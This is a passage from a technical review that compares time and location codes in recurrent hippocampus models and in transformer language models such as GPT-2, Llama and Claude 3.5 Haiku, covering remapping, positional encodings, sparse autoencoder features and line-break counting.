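A redesigned network of 2,048 units, trained to predict its next sensory input, developed both place-like and grid-like units. One example had 307 place-like and 58 grid-like units, and most of the grid-like units were in the half of the network that received no external input. So one network trained on one objective can develop two codes largely in different units, but nobody has shown this for time and location in the models of CA3.

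### Maps of twenty rooms

The network in *When and Where* builds on an earlier one from the same group. In *Time Makes Space*, Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2024) used a network with 1,000 units and only spatial input, and tested what happens when the agent changes rooms.

Their explanation of remapping is geometric. Nearby places give similar sensory input, so a room forms a smooth surface in the space of possible inputs. Ignoring recurrent connections, a unit is active on one side of a flat boundary in that space. If the boundary cuts off a patch of the surface, the unit has a place field there. A second room is a different surface, so the same boundary may cut it at an unrelated spot or miss it. Inhibition from other units can also silence a unit in one room and leave it active in another.

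In the basic test, the agent explored room 1, then room 2, then room 1 again. When it moved to room 2, 39 units stopped firing, 94 started and 130 were active in both rooms. When the agent went back to room 1, the fields returned to their original places. But the network kept learning on each visit, so it may have relearned the old map instead of recalling it.

A longer experiment separates these possibilities better. The agent cycled through 20 rooms 30 times, in a new order each time. In the third round, a room's map in the first few moments after the agent returned had a correlation of only 0.35 with the room's old map. By the thirtieth round, this correlation was 0.92. So the network needed time to recall the old maps early in training, but eventually recalled them almost immediately.

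To compare two maps, Wang and colleagues divided each room into a 20 × 20 grid and listed the average activity of every unit in every square, which gave a list of 400,000 numbers per room. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the lists. Between the second and third rounds, the average correlation was 0.710 for the same room and 0.164 for different rooms. They describe the maps of different rooms as orthogonal.

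The correlation of 0.164 is compatible with completely unrelated maps. Suppose the same 10% of units are active in two rooms, and each has a field that covers a fifth of each room, with its location in one room unrelated to its location in the other. The correlation will still be about 0.18, because the other units are silent in both rooms.

Low correlation between the rooms is also unsurprising, because the experimenters gave each room its own random sensory input, so even an untrained network would tend to respond differently in each. The network's ability to keep 20 maps and return to them is stronger evidence of learning.

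Wang and colleagues attribute remapping to the recurrent weights, which changed more than the input weights. Between the first two visits, the size of the change was 56% of the size of the original recurrent weights, compared with 17% for the input weights. The larger change didn't necessarily cause the remapping, though. To test this, one could restore the old recurrent weights while keeping the new input weights, then do the reverse, and see which brings back the old map.

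### Remapping with fixed weights

Pettersen and colleagues avoided relearning by freezing the weights before testing. Their network has 500 recurrent units and 100 output units. It receives the agent's velocity and a constant signal that identifies which of six environments the agent is in. It gets no sensory information about its location, so it has to track its location by adding up its movements and using the limits that the walls place on them.

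The network is trained so that a simple, fixed rule can estimate the agent's location from the output units. The rule assigns each unit a centre, which is the average of the agent's locations weighted by the unit's activity at each one. It then estimates the current location by averaging all the centres, weighted by the units' current activity. This training encourages place-like output units, so finding them is less surprising than it would be in a network trained only to reconstruct its input. The recurrent units mostly responded to the walls.

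To test remapping, Pettersen and colleagues moved the agent from a square room to one with a central wall and back. They correlated each output unit's activity map in one room with its map in the other. They also rotated one map by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and kept the highest correlation, in case the whole map had turned. For a baseline, they paired each unit with randomly chosen units.

The correlations between the two rooms were no higher than the baseline, meaning that a unit's map in the second room was no more like its own map in the first than like another unit's. The correlations between the two visits to the first room were clearly higher. This is global remapping, and it can't be the result of new learning because the weights were frozen. Many output units were also active in only one of the rooms, whereas the recurrent units mostly kept their preferred locations and changed how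 active they were.

When the experimenters stretched a familiar room to two or three times its width but left its identifying signal unchanged, many place fields also stretched and some split in two, which is called geometric remapping. When they mismatched rooms and signals, the signal determined which map appeared, apart from similar distortions. The global remapping is therefore mainly a response to a label the experimenters supply, and a network without that label might not remap in the same way.

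### What a low correlation between maps proves

A low correlation shows that the units' tuning has changed, but the same readout can still recover location. Suppose that in context A, unit 1's activity equals the location $x$ and unit 2 is silent, while in context B they swap. Both units' tuning has changed completely, but adding their activities still gives the correct location in both contexts.

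In *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference*, Low, Giocomo and Williams (2023) trained networks of 248 units to estimate location on a circular track while remembering which of two states a brief cue had last indicated. When the state switched, many units changed their fields or their overall activity, as neurons do in the medial entorhinal cortex. Yet a single linear readout gave the location in both states, with an average error of about 8 degrees after 300 steps.

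This is possible because the readout ignores most changes in activity. If $a_p$ is the list of activities at place $p$ in one state and $b_p$ is the list in the other, the readout weights $W$ give the same answer whenever

$$W(b_p - a_p) = 0$$

With 248 units and only two outputs for location, the activity can change in 246 independent directions without affecting the estimate.

In Low and colleagues' networks, the activity in each state formed a ring, and the two rings were nearly parallel, more closely aligned than the task required. Location and state occupied orthogonal subspaces. The two studies' tasks favour different arrangements. Low and colleagues used one readout for both states, so training penalised any change that affected that readout. Pettersen and colleagues recalculated the units' centres in every environment, so nothing in training favoured keeping the old ones.

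A correlation of zero also doesn't show that two maps use different subspaces. Take two units on a circular track with these activities at angle $x$:

$$\text{room A: } (\cos x,\ \sin x) \qquad \text{room B: } (-\sin x,\ \cos x)$$

Neither unit's tuning in room A correlates with its tuning in room B. But both maps span the same plane, and room B's map is room A's rotated by 90 degrees, so a decoder trained in room A will be wrong by exactly a quarter of a lap everywhere in room B. Wang and colleagues use "orthogonal" to mean that the long lists of activities in their maps have a low correlation. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the maps occupy orthogonal subspaces.

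### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured how a time code and a location code each change between tasks in the same artificial network. Yu and colleagues varied the balance of the two kinds of input but didn't test whether one code could change while the other stayed the same. The three studies of remapping measured only location codes. Lin and colleagues had an agent whose units carried joint information about time, place and stimulus, but they didn't compare the time and location codes between tasks.

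Bi and Zhou come closest to showing both codes in a suitable network. In one of their tasks, a pulse appeared at some location and a second pulse followed 600 to 1,200 milliseconds later. After a delay and a "go" signal, the network had to respond at the same location after the same interval. Time and location varied independently. Across 32 trained networks, the main directions in which activity changed with time and with location were at a large angle to each other. But the statistical test showed only that the angle was above 45 degrees, which is weak evidence because random directions are usually close to perpendicular. The location was also that of a remembered pulse rather than a moving agent.

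A direct test could add a velocity input to Yu and colleagues' network, so that it can track location when the sensory input is hidden. The agent would run on one of two circular tracks whose sensory inputs are unrelated. At some point a tone would sound, followed by a chime 6 or 9 seconds later, and the network would have to reconstruct the sensory input and predict the chime. The agent's starting point, speed and pauses would vary, so that location doesn't predict when the chime is due. One signal would identify the track and a separate signal the delay, because Pettersen and colleagues found that such a label alone can determine the map.

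After training on all four combinations, the experimenter would freeze the weights and apply the remapping procedure from the timed navigation game to each code. The predictions are:

| Change | If the codes are separate | If one code covers the whole situation |
|---|---|---|
| New track, same delay | Location code changes, time code stays | Both change |
| Same track, new delay | Time code changes, location code stays | Both change |

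Bi and Zhou's networks produced longer intervals by running through a similar sequence of activity more slowly. An experimenter who changes the delay should therefore compare time tuning before and after, both in seconds and as a fraction of the delay. If the tuning matches as a fraction of the delay, the network has stretched its old time code instead of replacing it.

An extension would use more tracks and delays and leave some combinations out of training. If the time and location codes work independently, the network should immediately predict the chime and track location in a new combination, because it has already learned each part. If it fails on new combinations but still succeeds on those it trained on, its codes are probably tied to particular pairings of track and delay.

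## GPT-2 and similar language models: sequence index against content

A language model that reads ordinary text can have a time code for sequence index, but it usually has no location to represent. Instead, content varies along with the index, including the words, the topic and the kind of document. Separating index from content shows that a time code is distinct from what the text is about, but not that it is distinct from a location code. The way Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line comes closer to a location code. The test is at least easy to set up, since an experimenter can put any word at any index.

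Many of the detailed results are old and come from small models, especially GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Newer work covers models that handle sequence index differently.

### How a transformer gets the sequence index

Tokens in a transformer exchange information through attention. Each token produces two vectors, a query and a key, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. The softmax function turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token receives a weighted average of the others' information. None of this depends on word order, so the network needs another source of information about order.

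GPT-2 learns a vector for each sequence index and adds it to the token's vector at the input. The time code is therefore in the residual stream before the first layer, and Wang (2026) reads it directly from the weights in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*.

Many newer models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, use rotary encoding. They rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its token's index. If $R(i)$ is the rotation for index $i$, then

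$$(R(i)\,q)\cdot(R(j)\,k) = q\cdot R(j-i)\,k$$

With rotary encoding, the attention score between two tokens depends on position only through the distance between them, so adding 100 to both indices doesn't change it. The rotation happens inside attention and adds no time code to the residual stream, where a probe would normally look. Some networks rotate only part of each query and key, and *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the rest can then match content regardless of distance.

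A model can also get the index from the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose an attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side) gives equal weight to every token it can reach, and only the first token carries a certain marker. Counting from 0, the token at index $i$ receives the marker with strength $1/(i+1)$. This strength falls as the index increases, so later layers can use it to put earlier tokens in order. Because this requires more than one layer, *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) limits its claim to models with several layers.

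A ramp like this is steep at the start and almost flat later. That may be why, in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), models with only a causal mask learned to favour the beginning of a sequence but not the end. Models with rotary encoding learned to favour both.

The causal mask still lets a rotary model have a time code. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for one in versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. For each head, they fitted a regression with a free parameter for every distance between two tokens, then added the two tokens' indices as predictors. The indices explained only an additional 1–2% of the variance on average, but an additional 24% in one Mistral head. In Llama, the average was about the same for random tokens as for Wikipedia text.

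Part of this effect is arithmetic, because later tokens spread their attention over more tokens, so each weight tends to be smaller whether or not the network has learned anything about time. Removing the mask reduced the effect, but it is unclear by how much. For Mistral, the paper reports that 12% of the effect remained across all heads and that at least half remained in every layer, but these figures can't both be true of the same measure.

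The rest of the time code was hard to locate. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction that best predicted the index in a small Llama model, the effect fell by 3%, whereas disabling 52 randomly chosen heads reduced it by 17%. However, removing a single direction is a weak test.

Some of the signal may be time since a starting event rather than sequence index. Llama and Mistral put the same start marker before every text, and many heads attend to it heavily. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the marker to index 8, the heaviest attention moved with it. Repeating this with a probe for sequence index would show whether the probe's readings after the marker drop by eight.

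### Splitting an activation into averages

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate index from content by averaging. Let $h_{c,t}$ be the activation at index $t$ of text $c$, in some layer. Averaging over all texts and indices gives the global mean $\mu$. Averaging over texts at one index, and subtracting $\mu$, gives the index mean $\text{pos}_t$. Averaging over the indices of one text, and subtracting $\mu$, gives the context mean $\text{ctx}_c$. The residual is whatever remains:

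$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

The equation holds for any set of numbers by the definition of the residual. Only the sizes of the terms and their relationships to each other are informative.

For example, suppose that a network has three units and reads a recipe and a match report:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (1, 6, 5) | (3, 6, 1) |
| Match report | (1, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 5) |

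The global mean is (2, 4, 3). The early activations average (1, 4, 3), so the index mean is (−1, 0, 0) for early tokens and, in the same way, (1, 0, 0) for late ones. The context mean is (0, 2, 0) for the recipe and (0, −2, 0) for the match report. The first activation in the table is then

$$(1,6,5) = (2,4,3) + (-1,0,0) + (0,2,0) + (0,0,2)$$

The index means and context means are exactly at right angles, even though position and content are not perfectly separated. Unit 3 falls from 5 to 1 during the recipe and rises from 1 to 5 during the match report. Its time code reverses between texts, as when a neuron's time tuning remaps between two tasks. Both averages cancel this reversal, so all of it ends up in the residual, which here is twice as long as the index mean.

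Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to about 6,400 sampled passages per model. These are the averages across layers for web text:

| Model | Source of index | Directions in index means | Relative size of index means | Cosine with context means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | Attention penalty for distance | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

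GPT-2's index means need only about 11 directions because they change smoothly from one token to the next and form a spiral. This smoothness was much weaker in a small transformer that Song and Zhong trained on addition. The size column also fits how each model gets its index, since only GPT-2 adds index vectors to the residual stream.

GPT-2's cosine of 0.05 may not be lower than chance, because the paper describes it in two ways. The table calls it an average, and two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. The text calls it a maximum over all pairs, with a random baseline of about 0.1, which would make GPT-2's overlap smaller than chance. Llama 2's cosine of 0.19 shows a clear overlap under either description, because its activations have at least 4,096 dimensions, where random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.01.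 The overlap also varies a lot between layers.

Song and Zhong say that the residual is not negligible and that they didn't study it thoroughly. A linear probe trained to predict sequence index from the residuals of all the texts together would fail, because the residuals at each index average to zero. The probe has to be trained on one kind of text at a time. In the example, a probe trained on the recipe's residuals would predict the time perfectly for the recipe but be wrong on every token of the match report.

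*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a similar split between a positional vector for each index, which is the same for all texts, and a "semantic vector" that contains the rest. Under this scheme, unit 3's time code would be part of the semantic vector.

### Sequence-index features in a sparse autoencoder

At GPT-2's input, every activation is the sum of a token vector and an index vector, so token and index don't interact. This makes the input layer a good place to test whether a sparse autoencoder separates the two. An experimenter can also generate every possible combination of token and index.

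A 2024 analysis of an autoencoder for this layer in GPT-2 small found that only about 50 of its 24,576 features mainly tracked sequence index. Each of these was active over a range of indices, with a bump like a time cell's. Neighbouring index vectors are so similar that the autoencoder would have gained little from a separate feature for each one.

The autoencoder was trained on texts 128 tokens long, and beyond that length it no longer separated index from content. Features for early indices became active again at late ones, and a feature for arrows such as "->" became active on the word fragment "leep". The autoencoder caused the problem, since GPT-2 adds its index vectors in the same way at every index. Autoencoders for Pythia, a family of rotary models, don't seem to have this problem.

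One proposed check is to calculate how much of each feature's variance the sequence index explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{Var}_t\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid t]\big)}{\text{Var}(f)}$$

Here $f$ is the feature's activation and $\mathbb{E}[f \mid t]$ is its average at index $t$. If every feature scores near 0% or near 100%, the autoencoder has apparently separated index from content. Suppose a feature is active only for the word "the" early in a text. If half of the tokens are "the" and half are early, the feature scores 33%, which correctly marks it as mixed.

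But a score of 0% can be misleading. Unit 3 in the recipe example scores 0% because its average is 3 both early and late, even though its value differs between early and late in each text. The check should therefore also include the share of variance that comes from the interaction between index and content, which is 100% for unit 3.

Sun and colleagues found sequence-index features throughout the layers of Gemma 2 2B, which uses rotary position embeddings, but features for distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph were prominent only before layer 10. A feature qualified if its rank correlation with the relevant distance was above 0.4. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in ranks, so a qualifying feature could still mostly reflect something else.

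### Features that last

Standard autoencoders process each token independently of its neighbours. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) shows that this suits Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B poorly. The activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. The activations also occupied more dimensions as the sequence index increased. This is an interaction between index and content, so subtracting the average activation at each index wouldn't remove it.

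Lubana and colleagues' autoencoder splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead chooses a group of features in advance and trains them to stay similar from one token to the next. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) questions the assumption that features should stay similar between adjacent tokens, because features for concepts often become active at scattered points in a text.

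Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide how long each feature lasts. Feature $j$ has a state $s_j$ that combines its previous value with the current token's activation $a_j$:

$$s_j(t) = \lambda_j\,s_j(t-1) + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j(t)$$

The state halves in about 7 tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.9$, and in about 690 when $\lambda_j = 0.999$, the highest value allowed. Most features were fast, and the slowest 1% carried information about the subject of the text.

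A slow feature represents lasting content rather than time, but its decay can indicate how much time has passed. If one event activates a slow feature and a fast one, the ratio of their states gives the time since the event, as with the ramping cells in mice. However, this decay is a property of the autoencoder. To show that the language model itself represents elapsed time, the probe has to recover it from the model's own activations.

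### Whether a probe's direction stays fixed

All of these methods assume that a direction means the same thing throughout a text and from one text to the next. Sun and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 2B that seem to violate this assumption. One pair of opposite features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

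Sun and colleagues then pushed the model's activations along these directions and asked a second language model which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. The second model couldn't tell in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features might still have a fixed meaning too abstract for anyone to have recognised.

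In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect whether an answer is factual, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions with no preceding conversation. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of false answers, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones.

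The probe might have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, which is the problem Jayabahu found with truth probes. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data. The new probe stayed fairly stable on general questions, but in a long conversation about whether the model was conscious, it reversed on questions about that topic.

Sequence index alone can't explain the reversal. When the model argued both sides in turn during the conversation, the probe's ratings switched back and forth, although the index only increases. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model also changed the ratings much less than the conversation did.

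These experiments don't show whether a probe for sequence index would be more stable. Song and Zhong found that GPT-2's index means still lay in about 11 directions on computer code, but they did not show that these were the same 11 directions. One could test the probe's stability by training it on prose, testing it on code and on conversations, and training a new probe wherever it fails.

### Deleting the index, and using it separately from content

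Wang tested how deleting a model's main index directions affects in-context copying, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what came next. For GPT-2, Wang deleted the two main directions of the learned index vectors from the residual stream before every layer. This reduced copying ability by 31% in the smallest model and by about 2% in the medium and large versions. If the index codes in those two versions also have about 11 directions, most of the code survived, so the small effect doesn't show that copying works without it.

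Pythia has no index vectors, so Wang estimated them by averaging the middle layer's activations over sequences of random tokens. These averages are Song and Zhong's index means, and using random tokens keeps topic out of them. In the largest Pythia model tested, deleting the two main directions removed 68% of the copying, but it also raised prediction error on ordinary text by 9.3 nats, leaving the model about as bad at prediction as random guessing.

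The deletion therefore disrupted far more than the time code, possibly because every random sequence began with a start marker. In Llama and Mistral, Ruscio and colleagues found that the marker's activation was about 14 times as large as a typical one. If Pythia is similar, the largest "index" direction may be the marker's. Repeating the estimate without index 0 would test this.

Another way to study separation is to change the network's design. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, point out that rotary encoding mixes content with distance. It treats a query and a key as sets of two-dimensional arrows, and each pair of arrows contributes

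$$\mu_q\,\mu_k\cos\big((j-i)\,\theta + \phi_k - \phi_q\big)$$

to the score, where $\mu_q$ and $\mu_k$ are the arrows' lengths, $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$ are their angles before rotation, and $\theta$ is the rotation per token. Content affects the angles as well as the lengths. If $\theta$ is 10 degrees, a change of content that turns the key by 30 degrees shifts the best-matching distance by three tokens. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' alternative lets content set only the lengths.

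They compared the two designs on a task that requires finding a letter by its content and then counting from it, such as naming the letter three places to the left of "z" in a random string. Transformers with rotary encoding got 11% right, and those with the new encoding got 95%. This is good evidence that mixing content and distance can make a task harder to learn, although it concerns the distance between tokens rather than sequence index. On ordinary web text, the new design lowered perplexity (roughly, the number of next tokens a model is choosing between) only from 15.85 to 15.45 in the largest models tested. Predicting ordinary text may rarely require a model to use content and distance independently.

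## Claude 3.5 Haiku breaking lines: where a token sits in a line

To predict line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width, such as old emails and court rulings, a language model has to track how far along the line it is. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, does this. A token's column is the number of characters since the last newline, so activity that tracks this number is a location code. There is good evidence that this code differs from a code for sequence index, but whether it also differs from a count of tokens since the last newline is less clear.

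In the study's main example, no line is longer than 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the text is about element 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. To get both cases right, the model has to count the characters in the line, infer the width from earlier lines, predict the next word and compare its length with the room left. None of these numbers appears in the input, which is a list of tokens.

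### The same word in different columns

Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped the text at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five, always breaking at a word boundary. Haiku adapted to every width, predicting newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

Rewrapping changes a word's column and can leave its sequence index alone. The opening of the Gettysburg Address shows how, if every word and every newline is one token and counting starts from 0:

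| Width | Text up to "fathers" (a slash marks a newline) | Sequence index | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Four score and seven / years ago our fathers | 8 | 21 |
| 30 | Four score and seven years ago / our fathers | 8 | 11 |
| 40 | Four score and seven years ago our / fathers | 8 | 7 |

A pure code for sequence index is the same in all three rows, and a pure code for column is different in each.

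Even at a single width, sequence index and column are only weakly correlated, because the column resets to zero at each newline while the index keeps rising. In a text of ten equal lines, the correlation is about 0.1. A time code that repeats at a fixed interval of tokens could still follow the column fairly well at one width, but not at widths that differ by a factor of ten. Varying the width also separates the distance from the left edge and the distance to the right margin, which add up to a constant when the width is fixed.

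### A good probe and a curved code

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, accounting for 98.5% of the variance. A linear probe finds the direction that best predicts the count and ignores how the activations move in every other direction, so this result doesn't show that the model represents the count along a straight line in activation space.

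Suppose that the counts lie at equal intervals around a semicircle:

$$h(\theta) = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta), \qquad 0 \le \theta \le \pi$$

The best linear probe for $\theta$ uses only the first coordinate, and its $R^2$ is $96/\pi^4 \approx 0.986$. That is as good as the probe on Haiku, although the points lie on a strongly curved path. (The close match is a coincidence, since Haiku's curve isn't a semicircle.)

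Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions accounted for 95% of their variance. The curve looked like a helix when plotted in the first three of these directions. The 95% figure covers only the averages, so it doesn't measure how much of a single token's activation depends on the count.

The averaging helps rule out sequence index. The average for column 20 includes tokens from early and late lines, so any code for sequence index mostly cancels. Line width doesn't cancel in the same way, because column 140 occurs only in very wide text. The far end of the curve may therefore partly represent wide lines.

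Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve represents many counts efficiently. On a straight line, 150 counts would either need very large activations at the far end or sit too close together to tell apart. A curve that bends through a few dimensions can keep neighbouring counts distinct without large activations. This reasoning applies to any long series of numbers, and GPT-2's vectors for sequence index also form a spiral. The shape therefore doesn't show whether a code represents time or location.

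The team also used a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once, to look for features. Ten features in the early layers had smooth tuning curves for column. Each was active over a range of columns, and the ranges overlapped so that two features were active in most columns. The ranges were wider later in the line. Reconstructing the activations from these ten features alone gave a curve close to the original, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

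The count isn't exact. When the team trained a separate classifier for each of the 150 counts, the typical error was about 5 characters.

### Moving the line break

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the directions that contain it from one early layer. This greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random directions.

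This is good evidence that the subspace matters for breaking lines and for little else in ordinary prose. It is only half the evidence needed to show that location and time are causally separate, because the team didn't test a task that depends on sequence index. Performance on such a task might also have dropped without much effect on the average prediction error.

The second test changed the count instead of removing it. At the word "called", in column 42, the team replaced the average activation for that column with the average for another column $c$:

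$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here $a$ is the original activation and $\mu_c$ is the average activation over all tokens in column $c$. Subtracting one average and adding the other is meant to change the count but keep what the activation represents about this word and sentence. The team did this in three adjacent early layers, and adjusted the word before "called" to match. If $c$ is 30, the model should act as though it had 20 characters left, which is enough for "aluminum".

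The substitution changed whether the model predicted a newline, even when the team restricted the substitution to the six-dimensional subspace. The tokens kept their sequence index, and the averages contain little information about index, so a change in the time code probably doesn't explain the effect. But the team describes this experiment for only one prompt.

A token in column 30 usually has fewer tokens between it and the last newline than a token in column 42, so $\mu_{30}$ and $\mu_{42}$ also differ in token count. The substitution would therefore move the line break in the same way if the model were counting tokens since the newline instead of tracking the column.

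### Comparing the column with the margin

The model also has to infer the line width. Features on each newline token represent the length of the line that just ended. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the line width with the current column.

A simplified version places both numbers on a circle. Let the query for column $i$ be $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$ and the key for line width $k$ be $(\cos\omega k, \sin\omega k)$, where $\omega$ is the angle per character. If the head's weights rotate the query by $\omega\varepsilon$, the attention score is

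$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The score is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. With $\varepsilon = 5$, column 45 in a 50-character line gets the same score as column 95 in a 100-character line. The mathematics is the same as in rotary encoding, except that the rotation acts on a learned code for column instead of on the sequence index.

With a straight-line code, the head could only multiply the column by the line width. Column 50 of a 100-character line (5,000) would then score higher than column 45 of a 50-character line (2,250), even though the first is 50 characters from the margin and the second is only 5.

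In Haiku, a boundary head aligns the directions that represent column and line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, archival version) reports that these directions have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. After the head's query and key weights are applied, the maximum is close to 1, and it occurs where the column is slightly smaller than the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such structure.

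A boundary head's output can be similar on either side of its peak, so one head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left in the line. One head, for example, responded almost identically with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model combines several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances. This sum lies mostly in a two-dimensional subspace. As before, removing the subspace mainly affected newline prediction.

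Near the end of the network, the model has to compare the number of characters left in the line with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found that the average activations for these two numbers lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces. When the numbers lie along two directions at right angles, a single flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. If they lay along one direction and the network added them, a line with 3 characters left and an 8-character word coming would give the same total as a line with 8 left and a 3-character word coming, even though only the second word fits.

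When the team applied such a boundary to real text, a randomly chosen token that came before a newline scored higher than a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time. But neither of the two quantities is a time code, so their orthogonality is not evidence about whether time and location are separate.

### A column estimated from tokens

The way Haiku computes the column makes the difference between time and location less clear. The main attention heads in the first layer all use the last newline as a reference point. One head attends almost entirely to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then shifts to recent tokens. Its output indicates a column between about 5 and 20 while it attends to the newline, and a column near 40 after the shift.

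The head estimates the number of tokens since the newline and multiplies it by an average token length of about four characters. It then raises the result if the tokens it attends to are long and lowers it if they are short. Other heads do the same with different offsets, and heads in the next layer refine the result.

A location code can come from a step count in this way, as it does when a rat adds up its own movements. But it matters how much of Haiku's code is the step count and how much is the correction. Suppose tokens average 4.5 characters, as in the study, with an assumed standard deviation of 2.5. In 150-character lines, the number of tokens since the newline would then predict the column with an $R^2$ of about 0.95.

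Five heads in the first layer reached 0.93, eleven heads in the first two layers reached 0.97, and the linear probe reached 0.985. These scores come from different kinds of readout, so the comparison is rough. The comparison suggests that the finished code contains information about token lengths, but also that a simple token counter would score nearly as high.

Gurnee and colleagues report no direct test of the column against either sequence index or tokens since the newline. They mention earlier work on token position only to point out that their code uses different units. Rewrapping can't separate the character count from the token count within a line, because both restart at the newline.

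The missing control is a version of the treadmill experiment in which characters per token takes the place of speed. One could wrap two texts to the same width, one with short words and one with long words. At three characters per token, including spaces, column 42 comes after 14 tokens, and at seven it comes after 6. A feature that tracks location in the line should peak at the same column in both texts, while a feature that tracks token count should peak after the same number of tokens.

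Some tokens in Haiku's vocabulary have no width, such as one that indicates that the next word starts with a capital letter. In a line with many capitals, these tokens would raise the token count without changing the column, just as time passes while someone stands still.

The mean substitution needs a similar correction. Let $\mu_{c,n}$ be the average activation in column $c$ when $n$ tokens have passed since the newline. Replacing $\mu_{42,9}$ with $\mu_{34,9}$ would change the column and keep the token count fixed. If the line break moved, the model would have to be using the column itself. Replacing $\mu_{42,9}$ with $\mu_{42,7}$ would change the token count and keep the column fixed, to test whether the model uses the token count.

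Another experiment supports the account of how the heads count. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a passage in some records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example about aluminium, without changing the line's length, disrupted the newline prediction. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect. The few that were strongly disruptive mostly resembled code, and many of them also drew the heads' attention away from the newline. Haiku's estimate therefore depends on where its heads start counting.

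### Place cells or time cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten column features to place cells on a one-dimensional track, but time cells that restart at each newline would fit the tuning curves about as well. Both kinds of cell have similar bumps, and, as in the models of the hippocampus, the widening of the later bumps doesn't distinguish them. The newline is a starting event, and a model reading text never moves backwards along the line. Distinguishing the two explanations would require varying the number of characters per token.

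The bumps may also come partly from the method. A crosscoder is trained to use few features at a time, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder can meet this constraint by covering a curve with features that each respond to a few values. The network's own units need not have bumps. However, crosscoders of three different sizes found features with very similar ranges, so the division isn't arbitrary.

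*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides some evidence about individual units in another model, Gemma 3 4B, which it tested on *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped at widths of 30 to 80 characters. Of the eight features with the cleanest bumps in one layer, seven matched single units that peaked in the same column. But across all layers, only 27 of 142 features with a bump matched a unit, and the test for a bump was loose. Some single units in that model therefore have bumps, but they don't account for most of the features.

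In a test for remapping, a new line width is the nearest equivalent of a new environment, and some of Haiku's features respond to it. Of three features that were active over about the same range of columns, one was active at all widths, another was more active in wide text, and the third was more active in columns near the margin. A column code that did not depend on width would produce only features of the first kind.

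The comparison with boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall, has better support. Haiku's boundary features respond to the number of characters left before the margin. The team varied the line width, so the features can't just be responding to the column. They also aren't just responding to the fraction of the line completed, provided that each boundary head keeps the same offset at every width, as the team's description implies. A head that tracked this fraction would need a larger offset in wider text, since a line that is 90% complete has 5 characters left if it is 50 characters wide and 15 if it is 150.

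The study's appendix describes features that are closer to representing location in two dimensions. In plain-text tables, some features respond to the row and others to the column. Column numbers repeat in every row, so the column features can't simply follow sequence index. Row numbers rise with the index, so separating the two would require varying the number of columns or the amount of text before the table.

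### Line breaking in open models

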